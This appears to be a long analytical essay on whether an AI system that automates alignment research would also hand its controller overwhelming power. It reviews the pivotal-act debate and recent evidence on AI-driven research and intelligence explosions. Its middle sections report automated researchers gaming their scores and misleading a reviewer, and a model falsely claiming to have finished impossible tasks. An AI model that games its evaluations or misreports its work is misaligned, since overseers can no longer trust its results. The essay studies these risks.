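# Control of an Automated Alignment Researcher as a Source of Decisive Strategic Advantage

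## Why was automated alignment research proposed in place of a pivotal act?

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system, or many copies of one, that does most or all of the work of alignment research. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in 2023 that it would try to build such a researcher. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now tests its own systems in the role. Both companies want help aligning systems far more capable than people, a problem their staff have not solved.

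An AI system good enough to do alignment research could probably also do capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at pursuing any goal. It might also help design defences and persuasion campaigns. Its controller, the person or body whose instructions it actually follows, might then be able to overpower everyone else. That would be a problem for defenders of automated alignment research, because part of the plan's appeal has been that it seemed not to require overwhelming power.

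The competing idea, the pivotal act, does call for such power. It is a single large action by which someone with powerful AI stops others from building dangerous AI. Most versions assume that the actor has a decisive strategic advantage, or something close to one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages that would allow "complete world domination", meaning a lead great enough for its holder to prevail over all others combined. The advantage is relative to the opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin its enemies without being able to rule them or survive their retaliation.

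### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He first argues that weaker and weaker actors will gain the means to build a catastrophic system, because the chips that train AI models are everywhere and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading project (the company, state or consortium with the most capable AI systems) becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He doesn't derive these figures, but his argument only requires the gap to be short compared with the time rivals would take to learn to build safely.

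If the leading project builds a safe system, it has protected the world only from its own product. A rival project, meaning any other developer able to build something comparably dangerous, can still make the fatal mistake six months later. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to restrain Facebook AI Research, his example of a careless competitor. He also thinks that restraint among the big developers would only delay the fatal mistake unless progress in chips and algorithms halted worldwide.

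So someone has to use the safe system to stop the others, and Yudkowsky thinks this requirement conflicts with safety. He argues that "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning no act is both weak enough for a harmless system to perform and strong enough to stop every rival. If one existed, people could probably perform it today without AI, and nobody has found one. The leading project would therefore have to rely on its system for plans that its own staff could not have devised, against opponents roughly as capable as that staff. A system that capable could also kill everyone, and it would be safe only because its builders had designed it correctly on the first attempt that counted. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which avoids meltdown only while people actively maintain it.

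Yudkowsky sets a low bar for calling a system "aligned". He would accept one that carried out a single great engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so his pessimism does not come from demanding perfect values or mathematical proof.

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models, and he imagines tiny self-replicating machines that would hunt down every one. He does not advocate this, partly because the machines would have to work in the open world, where the many complications would make the system behind them harder to align than necessary. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful a system would have to be to carry out a pivotal act. He thinks an act that really stopped all rivals would take slightly less ability than burning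 the GPUs, so an alignment method that could not cope with a GPU-burning system probably could not cope with any system strong enough to carry out a pivotal act. He does not disclose the act he has in mind, because every candidate he knows of lies outside the range of policies that people can respectably discuss.

Much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on the failure to find a gentle pivotal act, which he treats as strong evidence that none exists. He also gives almost no weight to modest contributions that might add up. A critic can accept his account of the danger and still reject the demand for one decisive action.

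Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had suggested to Yudkowsky in September 2021 that the pivotal act could itself be research, done by an AI that would "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Ngo thought this comparatively safe because the AI would be solving intellectual problems, not pursuing outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky thought it worse than engineering nanomachines, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both subjects more dangerous than nanotechnology. He argued that anyone who could trust a system that far should use it for some other pivotal act that required less trust.

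### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano (2022), an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, gave the fullest early answer later in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He concedes that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that persuading everyone not to build it would take geopolitical coordination of a kind that has often failed, and that no current plan for alignment is likely to work without heavy revision. But he rejects the idea that the danger has to be ended all at once.

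Christiano argues that aligned AI systems reduce risk in several ordinary ways at once. They advance alignment research, which helps people make later and stronger systems safer. They can demonstrate convincingly how dangerous a misaligned system would be, which might change what companies and governments are prepared to do. They also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities a misaligned system could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He gives no examples, but insecure computers and untapped ways of making money would fit, since well-behaved systems could patch the computers and take the profits first. None of these contributions has to be pivotal on its own. Christiano adds that the search for a single decisive act has itself done harm by encouraging unrealistic stories about the future and unrealistic ideas of what AI labs should do.

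This depends on useful AI arriving before lethal AI, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether it will. As Christiano reads him, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to improve themselves extremely fast before they can make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. Christiano expects self-improvement to look like ordinary research and development, with systems suggesting ideas, noticing flaws in them and proposing fixes, and contributing only a little at first. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he thinks it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. On his view, before any system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would already have transformed the world or destroyed it by less exotic means.

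Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its talents in the meantime, because training constantly selects for models that do impressive work. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he argues that they can learn beforehand by running experiments on weaker systems and studying failures in miniature. Yudkowsky also worries that people could not check an AI's contributions to alignment. Christiano answers that in virtually every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. His answer relies on experience in other fields, so it applies only to the extent that alignment resembles them.

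He describes his disagreements as mostly "stated without argument", and he does not present AI help as a solution. He asks why anyone would expect AI systems to solve alignment if humans cannot. He claims that faster AI research brings both the danger and the remedy forward, so speed alone does not prove doom. Events since 2022 fit his forecast of gradual help from AI better than they fit a sudden leap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume the remedy will keep up with the danger.

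Christiano's remaining objection is political. In many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts, an AI lab gains overwhelming hard power and then uses it for something limited, such as restricting the supply of powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the lab dictate "a new world order", and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how forcefully governments would respond to the possibility. Andrew Critch objected in the same year to labs forming such intentions at all. In Christiano's view, anyone who prefers this route to ordinary political influence needs extreme confidence that ordinary politics will fail. He grants that worldwide limits on computing would be a historically unusual success, but considers them much more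 likely than Yudkowsky considers human survival.

### From a "minimal viable product" to company policy

Jan Leike had already published a version of the research-first plan on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in March 2022, while working on alignment at OpenAI, so the plan did not begin as an answer to Yudkowsky. He called it a "minimal viable product" for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike reasoned that humans can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that a final solution to alignment may lie outside that share. But they might still manage the smaller task of building an AI system that is aligned and capable enough to help align its more capable successors.

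Such a system would not have to be cleverer than the best human experts. It could work faster and try many ideas in parallel, and people could pick the best of a hundred or a million. Like Christiano, Leike believed that judging an idea is often easier than inventing one. The system would not need access to the open internet, and it would not need to be fully aligned as long as it sometimes offered something helpful. Leike thought a shortage of talented people was holding the field back. Automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress on alignment.

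Leike recognized the main drawback, which is that the design of an automated alignment researcher might be close to that of a system that speeds up general AI progress more than alignment, since researchers in the two fields do similar tasks. He thought machine-learning research would very likely be automated anyway, in which case his project would not change the overall pace. He did not discuss what other developers might do in the meantime.

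OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, step by step. To align the first such researcher, the team meant to use AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, and then to search the resulting model for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The announcement's only commitment concerning rivals was to share the results widely and contribute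 to the safety of other companies' models.

The team lasted less than a year. Quartz reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had disbanded it after both leaders resigned, and that other research groups would absorb its work. According to Fortune (2024), the team never received the computing power it had been promised.

Leike continued to argue for the plan after the team had ended and he had moved to Anthropic, and he made the case more confidently in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He writes that aligning superintelligence may prove extremely difficult, but that people do not have to do it directly. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could still read and understand its work, because it would be in their own field. He argues that if humans could in principle align superintelligence, then so could a human-level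 automated researcher. He also warns that AI capabilities may improve so quickly once research is automatic that little time remains to solve that problem. Anthropic has begun to try the idea. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described copies of Claude working on one alignment problem, which the company had picked because success on it was easy to measure.

OpenAI's aim has widened since 2023, when it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's first priority was an automated AI researcher, which it would then work with on alignment. OpenAI hopes to have that system by March 2028 and says, "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." Pachocki's reason for combining the two is that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment has generally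 been closely intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. For instance, training models on human ratings of their answers made early AI assistants both better behaved and more useful.

Rohin Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's alignment team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, the company's main model, and concentrate on approaches that might suit superintelligence. The team now works on current models too, partly because near-future versions of Gemini might drive AI research and would need to be aligned by then.

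None of the three companies presents the plan as finished. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to fully self-improving AI. Pachocki wants governments or outside auditors to enforce shared safety standards, but he also argues that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called that reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. His criticism is partly fair. A defender can reply that other developers will build dangerous systems regardless, but that is the problem Yudkowsky started from.

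By the autumn of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted to slow down while the research caught up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of these companies, asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. He wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, even after allowing for the companies' "nebulous"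 plans to speed up safety research with AI.

### The objection in five premises

Christiano's warning about hard power applies whatever a lab's motive, including to a lab that set out to do alignment research and found itself far ahead of everyone else. The companies have begun to describe such a future themselves. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap of October 2026, Anthropic calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. These teams would work in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as weapons development, energy and AI itself. Pachocki warns of extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts.

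This leads to an objection to the research-first plan, which is that automated alignment research does not remove the problem of overwhelming power and only leaves a later state or leading project to decide whether to coerce rivals. Coercion here means making a project stop against its will, by law, threat, sabotage or force. Premises 1 to 4 concern power. The part about coercion also needs premise 5, so someone can accept the worry about power and still deny that anyone will have to coerce rivals.

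1. The skills are general. An AI system that can do most of the work of alignment research can also do capabilities research and other powerful technical work, or its developers can turn it to such work without much trouble.
2. General research skill yields a lead. A project that automates research before its rivals do, and runs many copies of the system at once, pulls ahead faster than they can catch up or copy its results.
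3. A large enough lead yields power. Its holder can convert better AI into military strength, secure defences, wealth and influence over people, until it has a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Someone controls the system. If the alignment work succeeds, the system reliably follows some person's or some body's instructions, and the power in premise 3 belongs to that controller.
5. Rival projects remain, and someone has to deal with them. A method for building AI safely does not compel anyone to use it. Some developers may refuse because of the safety cost, which is what they would give up in speed, money or performance, and a single refusal could be enough for a catastrophe. Whoever holds the lead must then persuade those developers, coerce them or live with the risk.

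## Can an AI system do alignment research without being able to do other powerful work?

Premise 1 of the objection is that the skills are general, and the simplest way to test it is to look at what alignment researchers do. Suppose one of them wants a chatbot to stop agreeing with users who are wrong. She thinks of a training method that might help, writes the code, trains a model, and checks whether it agrees with mistaken users less often without getting worse at other things. A colleague in capabilities research who wants the chatbot to be better at algebra follows the same steps, and both have to judge whether an improvement is real or a fluke.

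Alignment and capabilities research differ most at the end, when the alignment researcher still has to argue about what her result means. A model that resists flattery in a test might not resist it when the stakes are high and nobody is watching, and she can't safely find out by trying. Capabilities researchers also argue about concepts, such as which methods will keep working on larger models, but they can usually build the larger model and test the methods on it.

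Premise 1 covers two claims, and the first could be true without the second. The skills may transfer, so that a system able to train a model not to flatter users could also train it to do algebra. The outputs may also transfer, if a method invented for alignment itself makes models more capable, as training on human ratings did. A chemist who develops fire retardants could probably make explosives, for example, even though the retardants themselves are not explosive. If only the skills transfer, the danger arises only if the controller decides to redirect the system. If the outputs transfer, capabilities advance even when the controller uses the system only for alignment, and rival projects benefit from whatever the controller publishes.

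### What automated alignment researchers can already do

The best evidence about the skills comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In an earlier demonstration in April, nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on a single safety problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Chen and colleagues widened the test to ten kinds of misbehaviour: sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, hallucination, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

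For each failure, four copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose Anthropic model, first surveyed the research literature. Five more copies then worked in parallel. Each read the results so far, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing its results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the copies repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

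The score on each test was the share of the model's initial shortfall from 100% that the method removed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored 50%. The program combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a single test without improvement reduced the overall score to zero. It also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

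On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test that the automated researchers never saw. The gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool that runs a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures that these people tackled, the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans submitted one idea without being able to test and revise it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

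I would put more weight on a second comparison if it were not for one complication.

In 30 fresh runs, the automated researchers started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But the researchers in every run had read the same survey of human research, so the comparison only tests whether it matters who picks the starting point. They relied heavily on that research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods belonged to one family that builds on an earlier human paper.

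The study's most ambitious experiment came close to the plan Leike described in 2022, in which one AI system helps to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. The comparison somewhat overstates Sonnet 5's success, because it had been optimising for this audit, which covers only those ten failures.

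Some of the automated researchers cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data built to imitate the tests, and eight involved attempts to mislead the program that reviewed proposals (a few runs fell into more than one category). Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the failure it was meant to fix. Chen and colleagues warn that their systems weren't trying hard to escape detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a system that was.

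Little of this set-up is specific to alignment, which matters for premise 1. The researcher was an ordinary commercial model, and people supplied the alignment part by choosing the tests and writing the rules. If they had replaced the safety tests with a mathematics test, the same loop of proposing, training and scoring would have been capabilities research. The study didn't include that swap. It also provides much less evidence about the methods the researcher produced, because it checked whether they harmed capabilities but not whether they improved them. Some probably would, since a model that stops cheating on its tasks is more useful in any field, including capabilities research.

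### The same models on capabilities work

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes close to testing the swap. Its eight research tasks mix capabilities work with alignment work, ranging from choosing the data for a model's initial training to making a model resist hostile prompts. The benchmark measures "experimental taste", the skill of designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes the experiments, and a fixed copy of Opus 4.8 writes the code and runs them, with a budget of 40 hours on one chip.

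A model's score depends on how quickly it gets results. If the best human expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Opus 4.8, the model behind the automated alignment researchers, scored 0.84, slightly below the best expert on each task. The newer Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

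The scores of the leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models are rapidly getting faster at reaching an expert's result but only gradually getting better at going beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn found no submission with a truly new component, although the human experts didn't produce one either.

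Figures from inside the labs also support this conclusion. In September 2026, Shirin Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. That figure is for August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area where it works fully autonomously. Anthropic took these measurements itself, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard way to measure this.

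A large share of automated work doesn't translate directly into faster progress. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent among 130 research staff polled in March estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later examined the company's internal data. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier pace and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. METR cautioned that it had measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain.

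### Why capabilities research may speed up first

That caution matters more for alignment than for capabilities. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" work, researchers can judge success by a score. In what he calls normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments or mathematics usually settle them eventually. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy.

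Capabilities research includes plenty of work whose results can be scored, and some normal science. Alignment research includes both, along with conceptual work. Experiments on whether models fake good behaviour are normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating work like this. Researchers can inspect a model and repeat experiments on it far more easily than biologists can with an animal, and alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual work, such as identifying dangers that have not appeared yet, or judging an alignment method that nobody can test before relying on it. Such work is difficult because it is hard to check, not because the ideas are deep. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could test its predictions.

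Some direct evidence suggests that AI systems are weaker on tasks that have no score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues put human performance at 77%. Claude Opus 5 did no better than chance, although it was about as efficient as the best human experts on four TasteVal tasks.

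The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model, and it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. The experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, which makes the models' scores harder to interpret. This disagreement also illustrates the problem, because if experienced people often disagree about which alignment project is worth doing, they will struggle to train an AI system to choose well.

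Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* how this could end in disaster even if no AI system is plotting against its developers. They assume a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people assess whether the next is safe. The assessment has to combine many pieces of indirect evidence, because nobody can give a powerful system a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. People have to judge how well a test of honesty, for example, predicts behaviour outside the test, and they may be systematically wrong.

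Combining the evidence adds another source of error. Suppose ten papers each have a one in ten chance of being badly wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but if they all rest on the same assumption, and it has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Automated researchers make shared errors more likely, because copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots.

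Human research has these weaknesses too, but Bowkis and colleagues think automated research will hide its errors better. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. The systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an automated researcher might put "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Current systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Later work would expose such errors in most sciences, but a developer relying on flawed alignment research might release a dangerous system before anyone finds them.

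These difficulties don't stop a developer from automating the easier parts of alignment research, but they limit how much the whole field speeds up. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI does 90% of capabilities research but only half of alignment research, and does its share of each ten times faster than people, capabilities research goes about 5.3 times faster and alignment research about 1.8 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, alignment research could only double in speed until people automated the other half. These percentages are invented, but OpenAI describes the same effect in its own research, where the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

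Human attention is already scarce. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the AI agents that Anthropic's staff direct spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The more human judgement a field needs, the more this shortage will affect it. Chen and colleagues expect a related problem as alignment research moves on to failures that appear only over days of work. Each experiment will take longer, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

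How a company divides its computing power also matters. Mint reports that in one week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI, so automation was at least not drawing effort away from safety that week. Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

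Carlsmith gives two reasons to think the gap might close. First, there is a lot of money in solving these problems, because capabilities researchers also suffer when AI systems flatter them or cheat, and companies want to automate business strategy and drug discovery, which are hard to check too. Second, automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of checking. For instance, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this sort of empirical work would be enough to build a system that can then take on conceptual research.

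He also thinks it could come too late, because developers might train AI on tasks with clear scores until its abilities spread to everything else, and by then the system might be powerful enough to be dangerous. A mistake in a safety assessment might be impossible to undo, unlike one in capabilities research, which usually wastes a training run.

Nobody has measured how far alignment lags behind capabilities, and there is no obvious lag on the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied. But if conceptual work is the last part to be automated, a project with an AI system that can do most of alignment research will probably have had an automated capabilities researcher for some time. That would be worse for the research-first plan than premise 1, which says only that the two abilities come together.

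### Could a developer keep the system narrow?

A defender of the plan can accept that the skills overlap and still hope to build a system that uses them only for alignment. One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of its training. Carlsmith considers this because alignment research may require an AI system to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security, all of which could help it or its controller gain power. He agrees that some other research would involve fewer dangerous subjects. But developers train today's leading models on enormous amounts of internet text, which covers all of these subjects, and they would have to stop doing so to keep a model ignorant. Ignorance would also hinder the work, since a system can't do much about jailbreaks if it doesn't know how they work.

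Developers can instead train a model to refuse certain work. Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. But a model that refuses still has the underlying skill, and a controller who can train the model can usually train it to stop refusing.

Carlsmith also suggests that alignment research might not need systems with long-term goals or much awareness of their own situation. Limiting these traits is a promising way to make a system less likely to seize power for itself, but it does not stop a controller from using the system to gain power. A capable system with no goals of its own might suit such a controller very well.

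Restricting the system's tools has similar limits. When Chen and colleagues cut off their automated researchers' internet access, they detected no loss of performance. When they removed the literature survey, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Each result comes from a single run, so neither is firm, but the first suggests that a developer could isolate an automated alignment researcher from the outside world without giving up much useful work. That would make an escape or an attack harder. But the system would still need to be able to train models, which is the ability that capabilities research needs most.

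Restricting the tasks looks more promising. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods, yet it came close to the released model's score, so a system with a narrow job can evidently do valuable alignment work. But the restriction lay in the instructions and software around a general-purpose model, and the people who wrote them could have changed them. Such limits can protect a developer from accidents and from misuse by outsiders or employees, but they can protect others from the developer only if someone outside the company can enforce them.

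### Should safety researchers speed up the useful abilities?

Some supporters of automated alignment research would instead deliberately speed up the abilities that alignment needs most. The usual objection is that this would speed up capabilities too. Carlsmith replies that supporters needn't speed up any ability, because they can focus on using AI heavily for safety as soon as it is good enough. He still thinks speeding up some abilities is often worthwhile, especially those that overlap little with general capabilities research. He adds that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers would add little by comparison.

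That last argument works better for a small research group than for a leading project. If Anthropic or OpenAI trains its best model to be a better researcher, the contribution to capabilities may be large, and the company is itself one of those whose spending Carlsmith has in mind. Leike's argument that someone will automate machine-learning research anyway has the same weakness. Even if automation is coming, a leading project has some influence over when it comes and who gets it first.

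The overlap is also hard to avoid in practice. Chen and colleagues propose training AI to predict whether an alignment method will work before it is tested, so that researchers can save slow and expensive experiments for the best ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the ability to predict experimental results as part of a capabilities researcher's efficiency, for the same reason. They found that models have already closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. A developer who improved this ability for alignment research would also improve it for capabilities research.

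Other proposals overlap less with capabilities research. Chen and colleagues also suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of newly discovered misbehaviour into a realistic test for it. This would give automated alignment researchers a measurable target where they now have none, and would help much less with building a more powerful model. The tool wouldn't make the researchers any less general, but it could reduce the delay between automating capabilities research and automating alignment research.

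## How large a lead could automated research give the project that controls it?

The leading AI companies are a few months apart, and at the 2026 pace of progress that gap is too small for any of them to dominate the others. Premise 2 of the objection is that automated research would turn such a gap into a lead that rivals could not close.

Automating research creates a feedback loop. The project gains a workforce of AI systems, which improves the project's software, and the better software makes the workforce larger or more capable. If the loop is strong enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chip design involves a similar loop, since engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that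 the AI research loop could be stronger because AI systems are replacing people on a growing share of the tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the next round. Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper.

Automated research could give a project the equivalent of millions of researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research skill, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be wrong.

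Better chips would strengthen the loop, but they take years to design and manufacture, while a project can use better software almost immediately. A loop that needs only software can also run inside a single company. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country. If the explosion also includes chip production, they expect power to be spread across many countries and industries.

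### When does the loop accelerate?

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed for innovation in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the quality of the project's software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra labour speeds up improvement, so doubling E multiplies the pace by $2^{\lambda}$. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

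Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. If A doubles because the systems need only half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. So E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = k^{\lambda}$$

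Every doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, because the larger workforce multiplies the rate by $2^{\lambda}$ and the growing scarcity of ideas divides it by $2^{\beta}$. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last; if r is exactly 1, each takes the same time; and if r is below 1, each takes longer. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve beyond physical limits.

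(The philosopher Toby Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). That quantity also passes 1 when λ equals β, but the two are not otherwise interchangeable.)

The step from A to E is less certain when software gets smarter rather than cheaper to run, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably achieve very little.

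The most widely used estimates of r also come from Ho and Whitfill. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared growth in papers with growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates for three branches of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, so the vision data are compatible with a loop that fades.

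There are good reasons to distrust these numbers, which could be too high or too low. A count of language papers misses research from other fields that language models rely on, such as the computer vision work that produced residual connections. Computing power also grew throughout the period, and some ideas only help at large scale, so part of the apparent return to research may have come from the added computing power. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these could raise r.

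*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) focuses on the cost of running AI systems, which determines how many automated researchers a project can run. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency of running these systems has grown by about 0.92 a year, and research staff at the leading companies by about 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate is barely above the threshold, and the interval is consistent with either a strong explosion or a quick fizzle.

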